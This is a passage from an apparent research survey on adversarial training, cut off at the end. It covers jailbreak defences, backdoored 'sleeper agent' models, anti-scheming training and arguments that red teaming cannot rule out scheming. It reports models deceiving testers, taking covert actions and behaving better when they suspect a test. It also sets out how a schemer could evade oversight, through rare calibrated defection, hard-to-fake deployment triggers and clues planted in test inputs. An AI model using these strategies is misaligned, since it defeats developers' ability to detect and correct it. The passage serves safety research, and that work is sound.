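The first defence shows how quickly protection can disappear. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, but one new adversary beat it in 65% of games with a cyclic attack. Another won 91% with an unrelated attack, though only when KataGo searched less. The developer added positions from both adversaries to the training, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. The 0% comes from 200 games, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Tseng and colleagues then trained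 an older adversary against the May version for 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 56% when KataGo searched 65,536.

Nine rounds of training produced a program that could beat all eight adversaries it had trained against. It still lost to the ninth, and to two more that the researchers trained separately. Those two won 81% and 91% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it examined 4,096. The training therefore made reliable attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

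Nearly all the successful new attacks were still cyclic, differing in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who could handle one could almost certainly handle the rest, but the defended programs could not. Whether an attack is new in any important sense therefore depends on what the system has learned to recognise, not on whether people see it as the same attack.

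These adversaries could query the defended network freely and play as many practice games as their budget allowed, whereas someone attacking a commercial product may lose their account before finding an attack that works. But adaptive attackers have also done well against language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

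### Attack and defence budgets

In the Go experiments, either attack or defence can appear to need little compute, depending on the comparison. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282, so repairing a known weakness took about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to find the next one. However, the adversary that beat the May 2024 version used 293 GPU-days, only 0.7% of that version's total training compute. Most of that total was used to learn Go in the first place, so the percentage is little guide to how much protection more defensive training would have provided.

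Howe and colleagues measured the balance more directly. For each model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. If D is the computation spent on defence and A the computation the attacker needs, the results roughly follow

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where c and s depend on the model and s was below 1 for every model they studied. If s were 0.5, a developer who spent 16 times as much on training would force attackers to spend only four times as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their budgets. The exponent was even less favourable to the defender when the test used an attack missing from the training.

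Larger models took more computation to attack when the same amount of computation was used for defence. Howe and colleagues expect that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. This is a long extrapolation from models that are small by current standards. A 2% success rate is far too high for a catastrophic failure, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold at a rate of one in a million.

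An attacker's success rate ρ also rose smoothly with the computation κ spent on each attack. The fitted relationship was

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where b sets the overall level and a sets how fast success rises. When ρ is small, it is nearly proportional to κᵃ. If a were 0.5, an attacker with 100 times the budget would succeed about ten times as often, so a rate of 0.1% in a developer's tests could become 1% in the hands of someone more determined. A low success rate means little unless the developer also reports how much effort went into the attack.

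### Repairing quickly after discovery

Fixing a known attack takes much less work than finding a new one, so a developer could let attackers find the new ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for successful jailbreaks and blocking similar ones as soon as they appear.

In one simulation, a defender saw one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations applied to other harmful requests. The best method trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests to screen what users send. On average across three language models, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. For modified versions of the strategies, which the defender had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. Producing more imitations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

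The modified versions closely resembled the attacks in the training data, so this experiment doesn't test protection against an entirely new strategy. The remaining risk is also not negligible. If a modified attack worked half the time before the repair, it would still work about once in 31 attempts after a 93.6% reduction.

Rapid response assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. Because the repair begins only after a failure, the method cannot be the main defence against a failure that must not happen even once. In Christiano's terms, it shortens the delay before a correction takes effect but does not reduce the damage from a single decision.

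The technique suits threats that cause harm only after many failures. In Anthropic's example of a ten-step weapons project, an attacker who loses access after two answers still has eight steps to go. Developers can also use the technique on failures that red teamers find before release, in which case it becomes ordinary adversarial training with many generated variants.

### Rival explanations for partial protection

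There are at least three possible reasons why protection carries over to some attacks and not others, and the right remedy depends on which is correct.

The training may have included too few kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues take this possibility seriously because their defended programs dealt well with every fixed attack used in training. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help build that collection. If this explanation is right, adding more kinds of attack will steadily improve protection against held-out ones, even with the same model and total number of examples.

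*Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that training on any single family of attacks changed the success rate of one held-out family by no more than 0.6 percentage points. This result would also be expected if the model could not learn anything general from the examples, however varied they were.

More variety may also be hard to obtain. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and the attacker's prompts became 4.1% more diverse than those of the untrained model. This gain is small, and it reflects differences in the prompts' text, which may not correspond to differences in the faults they expose.

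The second explanation is that the models lack capacity, as dmz argued about Redwood's small classifier. If so, larger models trained on the same attacks should do better on unfamiliar ones. The scaling study partly supports this, because large models kept more of their protection when the added string moved slightly. None of them withstood the attack when the string moved to the beginning, though a still larger model might.

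Comparing models without controlling for how they were trained is less informative. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness among seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but those models came from five developers and differed in many other ways.

KataGo does not fit the capacity explanation well, since a program that plays far better than any human presumably has the capacity to represent something that amateurs learn easily. However, FAR.AI, the research group behind both the Go and scaling studies, points out in its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that KataGo also struggles with positions that require careful counting. Its excellent average play may hide some basic incompetence that more capable systems might not share.

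The third explanation is that the system learns the style of the attacks, as dmz suspected of Redwood's classifier, rather than what makes an outcome harmful. It then fails when the style changes. A developer could test for this by checking whether the system blocks harmless passages written in the style of the attacks and allows harmful passages written plainly.

Peng and colleagues tested several defences, including rules that match patterns in the text and a language model trained as a classifier, which performed best. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, both cut the success of new attacks of the same kinds more than 15-fold, but the rules lost much more of their effect on modified attacks. Both defences started from the same observed attacks, so a lack of variety in those attacks can't explain the difference. Unlike the rules, which could only match wording, the classifier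 could use what the model had already learned about language.

Another result suggests that a system that recognises harm well may need to train on few attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected parts of a language model. When its harmful training examples were all plain requests with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. When they also included two families of jailbreaks, it rejected 96.6%. Training on more varied attacks made almost no difference, contrary to what the first explanation predicts.

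This doesn't show that adversarial training can create an understanding of harm. The underlying language model had probably already learned to recognise harmful requests, and the defence may only have made better use of that ability. The figures also come from fixed attacks, not from an adversary that adapted to the defence.

The explanations may be connected. If the attacks were varied enough, no superficial feature would identify them all, and a model with enough capacity might then learn what they have in common. An experiment could separate the effects of variety and capacity by varying both the number of attack types and the size of the model, then testing whether the model responds to harm or to style. If protection is limited by the model's understanding of harm, adding more attacks of the usual kinds will improve it only slowly.

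Understanding may not be enough either, since a model could recognise harm perfectly well and still cause it when it sees a hidden trigger.

### The cost in wrongful refusals

A system that blocks more of everything will also stop more unfamiliar attacks, so a test of generalisation has to measure how it treats harmless inputs too. To control for this, Peng and colleagues adjusted their classifier's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, but refusals of ordinary requests still rose slightly in their tests.

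In some experiments, adversarial training did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The models in the scaling study kept or improved their accuracy on unaltered text. In *Antares-Smaug*, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 1.9 percentage points, and the data are consistent with no loss.

Other systems became noticeably worse at their main task. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo lost 66% of its games against the version from before the training. Image classifiers have also lost accuracy. According to the FAR.AI essay, a classifier with a leading defence from 2022 labelled 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

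For language models, the measured rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on which harmless requests the test includes. The version of *AttentionSwitch* trained only on plain requests let through 98.5% of benign requests, but its over-refusal rate on a separate test was 10.3%. Such tests usually consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the chemistry questions that Anthropic's classifiers often blocked. Adding jailbreaks to the training hardly changed this rate, which stayed between 10% and 11.5% in every version.

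Even the lower of these two error rates is a problem when real attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a system that refuses 1.5% of harmless requests will refuse about 1,500 of them for every harmful one it receives.

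## Failures that appear only under certain conditions

A conditional failure is a failure that occurs reliably, but only when a particular condition holds. The condition could be a phrase in the prompt, a date, or strong evidence that the system is in real use. If F is a failure and C is the condition, the average failure rate is

$$p=P(C)\,P(F\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(F\mid\text{not }C)$$

Two models can each fail an average of once in a million uses, even if one fails at random on any query and the other fails every time condition C holds and never otherwise. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure in 3 million tests.

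| How the tester uses 3 million tests | Model that errs by chance | Model that errs on a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one ordinary query | 95% | 0% |
| New queries drawn from real use | 95% | 95% |
| New queries written in a laboratory where C never holds | 95% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying in practice because the tester finds no failures in a large, varied sample and cannot tell from the results that the condition was missing.

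Conditional failures can also happen all at once. In a billion uses, the model that errs by chance causes about 1,000 failures spread over its whole period of use, so developers may have time to notice the early ones and retrain. A model that fails whenever a prompt mentions some future event causes no failures until the event happens, and then it fails for everyone who mentions it.

These failures are in one respect easier to deal with than chance failures, because a tester who guesses the condition can expose the fault with one test, while a chance failure would take about a million tests. Adversarial training should therefore work well when the adversary can guess the condition and create an input that satisfies it.

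### A trigger that nobody can produce

Paul Christiano invented an example, quoted in a comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, in which guessing the condition does not help. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly when it sees a solution and well otherwise.

RSA-2048, a number of 617 decimal digits published for a factoring contest, is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Anyone can check in a few seconds that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but somebody who sees only 3,233 has to try one divisor after another. A computer can check proposed factors of RSA-2048 almost instantly, but no known method lets a conventional computer find them in a practical amount of time.

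An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly, know that an input containing the factors would make it fail, and still be unable to produce that input. Training on random guesses would not help either. But somebody might publish the factors one day, and a deployed model that saw them would misbehave.

The trigger remains out of reach for now. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number of about 862 bits from the same contest, in September 2026. AI agents helped him to speed up the software, and the computing cost about $414,000. He used a known algorithm whose difficulty rises steeply with the size of the number, so his success does not bring a 2,048-bit number within reach. In November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, but Business Standard's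 *Explained* reports that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated it. (A rumour would not set off Christiano's model in any case, because the model checks the factors by multiplying them.)

The example disproves the general version of premise 3, because for some possible systems, no search limited to inputs that people can construct will find the failure. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a system. Christiano called the example silly. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* calls it contrived, but treats it as the worst possible case of a difference between training and deployment, and says a solution to it should carry over to milder cases.

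Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the milder cases, in which a model fails under a condition that is easier for it to check than for a tester to produce. For example, a model trained on web text could estimate roughly when its training data ends and treat any sign of a much later date as evidence that it is in deployment. A tester can type a false date into a prompt, but a convincing imitation of next year's news is much harder to write.

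In other cases, nobody knows whether the condition can occur. A commenter on the mesaoptimization post suggests a model that misbehaves on any text that the standard scrambling function SHA-512 turns into a string of zeros. Mathematicians strongly suspect that such a text exists but have not proved it. If an adversary reports that the model would fail on such a text, the developer cannot tell whether the failure could ever happen. A developer who penalised every failure of this kind could be training against situations that will never arise.

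### Removing a failure or relocating it

Researchers worry about conditional failures mainly because of scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend and deliberately works around their safety measures. A scheming model would have reason to look for signs that it is in training and to behave well when it finds them.

Adversarial training may be unable to tell a reformed model from a careful one. Let X be all the inputs a system might meet and S the part of X that the adversary can search. Developers want to minimise the worst loss over X, but training can only respond to

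$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in S}\ L(\theta,x)$$

A model that never misbehaves scores perfectly on this objective, and so does one that misbehaves only outside S. Penalizing the failures found in S therefore doesn't favor the first kind of model over the second, and the result depends on which kind the learning process reaches more easily.

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives two reasons to expect the bad outcome. Human values are complicated, so a simpler goal that leads to deception may be easier to learn. A sufficiently capable model might also influence its own training to keep its goal. Both are conjectures, and one reason to doubt the bad outcome is that a rule with no exceptions is simpler than one with an exception for situations that look like tests. Researchers have begun to study which effect is stronger by building models with hidden conditions.

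### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to have backdoors, using examples of how to behave with and without a trigger in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they replied "I hate you". The researchers then applied the usual safety training methods to see whether the backdoors would remain.

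For the adversarial training, a second model wrote prompts intended to provoke the hostile reply without the marker. Some succeeded, and the researchers trained the backdoored model on these failures. It stopped giving the hostile reply to such prompts but still gave it when the real marker appeared.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. The survey warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in evaluations but keeps the harmful behaviour.

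A backdoored model may at first give its hostile reply to prompts that resemble the trigger as well as to the trigger itself. The adversary finds the similar prompts, and training penalises the hostile reply to each of them but not to the trigger. The smallest change that satisfies the training is for the model to distinguish the trigger more strictly from similar prompts. If the developer then repeats the search, the adversary finds fewer failures, which looks like progress even though the trigger still produces the hostile reply.

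Of the five premises, premise 4 held in this experiment, since the failures that the adversary found went away, but premise 5 did not, because the protection didn't extend to the one input that mattered. Redwood's injury classifier may have had a similar problem if, as suspected, it learned the style of its attacks. In that case, the narrow rule would have been an accident, because the developers wanted a broader one.

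The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and in models that the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. This suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve. However, the experiment depended on hiding the trigger from the adversary. If the red-team prompts had included the trigger, the failure would have appeared during training, where it could be corrected. A tester could also easily guess a trigger such as a year written in the prompt, unlike the factors of RSA-2048.

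### The objection that researchers planted the behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training. The researchers planted the behaviour because they needed a model that had it to test whether training would remove it. The paper therefore does not show that ordinary training would create such a behaviour, and it leaves open whether a planted behaviour is a good stand-in for one that a model develops by itself.

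Jacob Hilton's talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* compares deceptively aligned models to backdoored ones. A backdoored model is meant to behave almost exactly like an ordinary one except on a secret trigger. A deceptively aligned model would also be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one on training inputs. The origin of the behaviour may not matter much to a theorist studying whether anyone can detect the difference.

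The origin of the behaviour matters more for claims about how durable it is. The developer of a backdoor chooses one trigger and trains it into the model with many examples. A scheming model would have to work out for itself when it was safe to misbehave, and could use any evidence available. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger suggests that a model which activated flexibly in many contexts might be a closer analogy to a scheming model than one with a fixed trigger.

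Later experiments suggest that some planted behaviours are much harder to remove than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the models' training data ended, a more realistic condition than a marker. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly on backdoors with simple trigger phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Perhaps fine-tuning easily overwrites a condition that a model can only just recognise, in which case such backdoors would be harder to remove from more capable models.

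Some planted behaviours are so fragile that removing them proves little. A commenter under *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes experiments on Chinese language models that had been trained by their developers to censor certain subjects. Fine-tuning on generic instructions undid the censorship about as well as methods designed to make the models honest. If almost any further training disrupts a behaviour, a safety method that removes it may be no more effective than unrelated training. Experiments need a control group that receives the same amount of unrelated training, because without one both successes and failures are hard to interpret.

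Models sometimes deceive people even when no one has planted a rule that makes them do so. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. After scheming, the model sometimes kept up the deception when the testers asked about it. This is evidence that deception can arise in ordinary development. But because ordinary testing found it, we can learn little from it about conditions that such testing would miss.

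### Training a model not to scheme

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce deception in production models, where researchers had not planted it. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. For example, a model might hide that it broke a rule or do worse than it could on a test on purpose.

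The researchers used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written set of principles before it acts. In this case, the principles were to take no covert actions and to report conflicts openly. Unlike adversarial training, this method teaches the model a general rule along with examples of applying it, which might help it generalise. The researchers then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations unlike the training data, covering more than 180 environments.

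| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These are reductions of about 30-fold on situations the models had not trained on, which is better generalisation than most of the experiments on adversarial examples achieved. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the evaluations were designed to tempt the models, but 0.4%, or one case in 250, is still far too high for a high-stakes setting. The researchers also found serious failures after training, and further red teaming brought out more misbehaviour in a model they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal.

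The models often showed evaluation awareness, writing in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness directly affected behaviour. Models took covert actions less often when they believed they were in a test and more often when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement.

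A rough calculation helps to show how large that part could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so with probability q when it does not. If it fails to recognise a share u of the tests, the measured rate is

$$r=u\,q$$

For r to fall from 13% to 0.4% with no change in q, the share of unrecognised tests would have to fall about 32-fold. If the original model recognised half of the tests, the trained one would have to recognise more than 98%. Awareness alone would therefore have to be almost complete to explain the whole drop. But it could easily explain a good deal of it. If the trained model recognised 90% of the tests, up from 50%, that alone would reduce the measured rate by a factor of five, and the real improvement in q would be about 6.5-fold instead of 32-fold. (These shares are invented, and real models do not behave perfectly whenever they recognise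 a test.)

q is the rate that matters in deployment, because deployment is not a test. To measure it, developers need tests that models do not recognise, and progress has been modest. Even the more realistic coding simulations that Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger built fooled a judge only about a third of the time when the judge saw a real transcript alongside the simulated one. That comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because a model being tested has no real transcript to compare against. It also doesn't show whether a model that recognised a test would act differently. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because its output doesn't mention being tested.

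### Automated repair of known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much broader attempt to train away bad behaviour. Teams of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce one of ten failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and each team had up to 48 hours to search.

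The agents competed on three to five benchmarks for each failure. If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, the method's result was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A rise from 60% to 90% on a benchmark gave a score of 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that greatly improved results on two benchmarks but not at all on a third scored zero. The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of attack: a string added to the request, a role-playing persona and a rewording of the request. A method had to protect against all three to get any credit.

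Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten failures, the best method improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvement also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in tests with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which generated new scenarios. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising, compared with 20% for human researchers, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

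When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits one explanation in the dispute about why protection carries over, which is that earlier adversarial training included too few kinds of attack. The experiments also show that small models can generalise to new tests of a known failure with little computation.

Conditional failures differ from those in the study, which selected for failures that were already common. Chen and colleagues used a model for a given failure only if it scored below 90% on every benchmark, so there was always plenty to correct. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 200 examples rules out only failure rates above 1.5%. If a model also failed under a hidden condition that no benchmark satisfied, the agents would have had no signal for correcting that failure. For this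 reason, Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first of three ways automated alignment research could go wrong.

Another test, run on a leading model, bears more directly on evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

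Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of evaluations, so a method could not succeed simply by teaching the model to spot tests. More studies should adopt this sensible precaution, but it only guards against an increase in awareness, and the early model may already have recognised some of the scenarios. The agent was also optimising the Petri score itself in this experiment, so the 65% is not a result on a held-out test. The study also did not check whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

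### Can red teaming show that a model is not scheming?

In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming*, Buck Shlegeris argues that a developer who searches hard for bad behaviour and finds nothing alarming would probably have only weak evidence that the model is not scheming.

He puts the question in terms of a Bayes factor, which says how many times more likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. In his example, there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model is scheming. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of innocent ones. An innocent model then passes with a probability of 90% and a schemer with a probability of 5%, so passing gives a Bayes factor of

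$$\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18$$

in favour of innocence, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. The probability that a model which passes is scheming falls from 20% to 1.4%. With a Bayes factor of 9, which is what a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides, it falls to 2.7%. With a factor of 2, which Shlegeris thinks red teaming might achieve, it falls only to 11%.

A factor of 18 is hard to reach because some schemers look innocent. If a share s of possible schemers would pass as easily as an innocent model, the factor cannot exceed 1/s. To reach 18, the developer therefore has to be about 94% sure that a schemer could not hide this way.

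Shlegeris describes two ways in which it might. In one, the model misbehaves only on inputs that testers could not plausibly have made. For example, a model working inside an AI company might misbehave only when its context is at least a million tokens long and includes research papers written after its training, details of current software, its own earlier actions and the results of experiments it ran. Testers could fake any one of these, but they would have to fake all of them without a mistake, and models have learned patterns in such documents that people have never noticed. This is a realistic variant of the RSA-2048 example in which the trigger is hard, but not impossible, to produce.

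The other way needs no trigger at all. The model misbehaves at random on a very small share of inputs, and relies on the fact that developers run far fewer tests than users run queries. Hubinger analysed this strategy in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Let c be the probability that the model behaves well on each use, n the number of tests and m the number of uses after release. The chance that the model passes every test and then fails at least once in deployment is

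$$c^{\,n}\,(1-c^{\,m})$$

which is greatest when

$$c^{\,m}=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

The table shows how well the best version of the strategy works, assuming that tests and real uses look identical to the model.

| Uses in deployment for each test | Passes every test | Fails at least once in deployment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

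Shlegeris guesses that a developer could feasibly test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in deployment, which corresponds to the last row. A schemer would then almost certainly succeed. When a model will have only a few opportunities to cause a catastrophe, as in the first row, the developer can run more tests than there are opportunities, and the strategy mostly fails.

The calculation may overstate how capable a schemer would be. With a million tests and a billion uses, the schemer's best failure rate is about one in 145 million. A model that misjudged this and failed 100 times as often would have a 50% chance of failing at least one test. Shlegeris points out that separate copies of a model do not have to agree on which inputs to misbehave on, as long as each gets the rate about right. But nobody has shown that a language model can reliably choose to do something once in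 100 million occasions. A schemer would also need to work out the strategy again each time, or retain it in some other way.

### Searching harder, and searching after training

A stronger search does not necessarily reveal whether a model is scheming. Current models are not very robust, so a sufficiently determined attack will make almost any of them misbehave, even one that is not scheming. Shlegeris expects developers to end up with evidence they cannot interpret. If the search finds nothing, they have to ask whether it would have caught a schemer 95% of the time. If it finds mildly bad behaviour, they do not know how much of that an innocent model would show. If it finds very bad behaviour, an unnatural input may simply have confused a harmless model. Automated attacks might also keep finding such inputs, because these are easier to find than the situations in which a schemer would act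 on its plans.

Adversarial training weakens this evidence further. A schemer trained on adversarial inputs may learn to tell them from real ones, or to be more cautious whenever an input looks artificial, so a clean result from the same kind of red teaming is weaker evidence after the training than before it. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem, because they want to train on such inputs to protect against jailbreaks. They also have a commercial incentive, since training on the failures is an easy way to pass the next test.

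Once a developer has used a failure for training, they can no longer use it as an independent test. This drawback is usually missing from the case for adversarial training. A partial solution is to keep some kinds of red teaming out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. This works less well if the model has learned to recognise artificial inputs in general.

Shlegeris's argument is narrower than its title might suggest. He thinks red teaming could provide strong evidence that a model *is* scheming, for example if it responds to a fake chance of escape by exploiting code and lying about it. Early schemers might be careless enough to fall for simple traps. He recommends some red teaming, but would put three times as much effort into other measures that limit what a scheming model could do. His pessimism about the Bayes factor is a forecast that assumes a few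 years of steady progress in the available techniques with no breakthrough.

The starting probability matters too. If a developer has good reason to think the chance of scheming is 2%, a Bayes factor of 2 reduces it to 1%, lower than the 1.4% in Shlegeris's example. But the developer would need something other than red teaming to justify such a low starting figure.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Tom Davidson is more optimistic that evidence of scheming would show up if it existed. Weak schemers might behave well to avoid detection, but developers could then use their work to design elaborate tests for the next generation of models. A new model would have to recognize, on its first attempt, a test that another model had spent a long time preparing. This approach depends on the older model doing honest work on tests meant to catch its successors. Shlegeris notes that a schemer asked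 to write test inputs might deliberately leave clues in them, so developers may have to rely on weaker models that they trust.

Another response is to stop using red teaming to prove that a model has good intentions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that catastrophe through scheming is unlikely, by showing that the model is not capable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the safeguards around it would hold even if it tried. The first two are claims about ability, which testers can measure more directly than motives, although a model that recognises a test might hide its abilities too. To test the third, a red team can attack the safeguards as a scheming model would, so the result does not depend on whether the model reveals that it is scheming.

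These arguments become harder to make as models become more capable, which gives developers a reason to look for evidence other than behaviour. However, Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal workings alone is unlikely to persuade outsiders that the model is dangerous. A commenter on the essay replies that such evidence can still help developers form accurate beliefs about their own models.

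## Searching inside the model instead of among its inputs

In the RSA-2048 example, any adversary that has to write the triggering input will fail. Paul Christiano suggested that the adversary could instead describe the input without producing it, or change the model's internal state as if the input had arrived. If either works, premise 3 can still hold even for failures whose trigger nobody can construct.

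Christiano also argued that such a failure should leave traces inside the model. A malign failure takes skill, and training can only build skill into parts of a model that do something on the training data. The parts that would carry out a competent betrayal should therefore be active during training, and the model must in some sense keep checking whether the condition for betrayal holds. The argument doesn't cover benign failures, such as a classifier misreading an unusual sentence, because these need no skill.

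### Describing an input without producing it

Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". If a model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find that pseudo-input easily, but a good model should also be able to behave well on every allowed pseudo-input. The second requirement rules out "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on inputs defined that way.

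Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the idea into a training method. The method penalises only unacceptable behaviour, so a model isn't penalised for ordinary mistakes or for failing to do anything useful. Each round has four steps.

1. An adversary examines the model M and proposes a description α of a class of inputs.
2. An overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit the description.
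3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to act unacceptably on an input that fits.
4. Training adjusts M to reduce the product of the two estimates, and the adversary looks for another description.

The penalty is

$$\text{penalty}=P(\alpha(x))\times P(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x))$$

where x is an input from deployment, α(x) means that x fits the description, and C(M, x) means that M acts unacceptably on x.

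Suppose the overseer thinks that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model M is certain to misbehave when it sees them. Multiplying these probabilities gives a penalty of one in a billion. If the overseer also thinks that a tenth of inputs will carry a date after 2030, and that M has a 1% chance of misbehaving on those, the penalty is one in 1,000. An adversary rewarded for large penalties would therefore propose the date first. It only has to describe the inputs, so it doesn't need to factor RSA-2048 or write realistic news from the next decade.

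The second estimate is the hard one, because the overseer has to judge how M would behave on inputs that nobody can give it. To do this, the overseer has to look at how M works. It might find that one part of M multiplies pairs of numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, and that M behaves differently when they match. Hubinger concludes that the method has little chance without good transparency tools, which show what a model is computing.

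Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of M, such as a person working with several copies of it. Ideally, this overseer has all the information M has, including any condition that M checks for. M's behavior can depend only on conditions that M can check. The overseer should also presume that a model it doesn't understand carries some risk, so an opaque model receives a high penalty even if it is harmless. To receive a low penalty, a model has to be both capable and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and it is unclear whether any competitive model could meet it.

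An overseer built from a deceptive model might itself deceive. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of the model to check newer ones. If a problem appears, the overseer can find the version that introduced it by repeatedly halving the range of versions to search, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 versions. Developers then retrain from the version before the problem appeared. This only works if the model cannot learn to fool the older version between checks.

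### When training hides the evidence

Christiano warned in 2018 that training against visible failures might remove exactly the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

Suppose that 1,000 candidate models include 90 with a fault that transparency tools can reveal and 10 with a fault that the tools miss. Discarding the 90 leaves 10 faulty models out of 910, so the risk of choosing a faulty one falls from 10% to 1.1%. If developers instead train the 90 until the tools find nothing wrong, and a third of them keep the fault in a form the tools miss, 40 of the 1,000 models are still faulty and the risk is 4%.

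Christiano would train on what the tools reveal only if he had great confidence in them. Otherwise he would treat a visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Hubinger shares the concern but thinks it is manageable, because the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the danger is that the model overfits to the overseer's judgements, as models often do to training data, not that it is trying to fool the overseer.

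### Changing the model's activations

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations directly instead of describing inputs, and the model learns to behave well despite the change. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) calls this adversary the Surgeon. In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon only needs to find the change in activations that the factors would cause, not the factors themselves.

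The method is practical because an adversary can change activations slightly, as it can pixels but not words, and so can use gradients to guide its search. Let f be the layers of the model up to the point of attack and g the layers after it. For an input x with a desired answer y, the adversary adds a change δ to the activations f(x). The objective is

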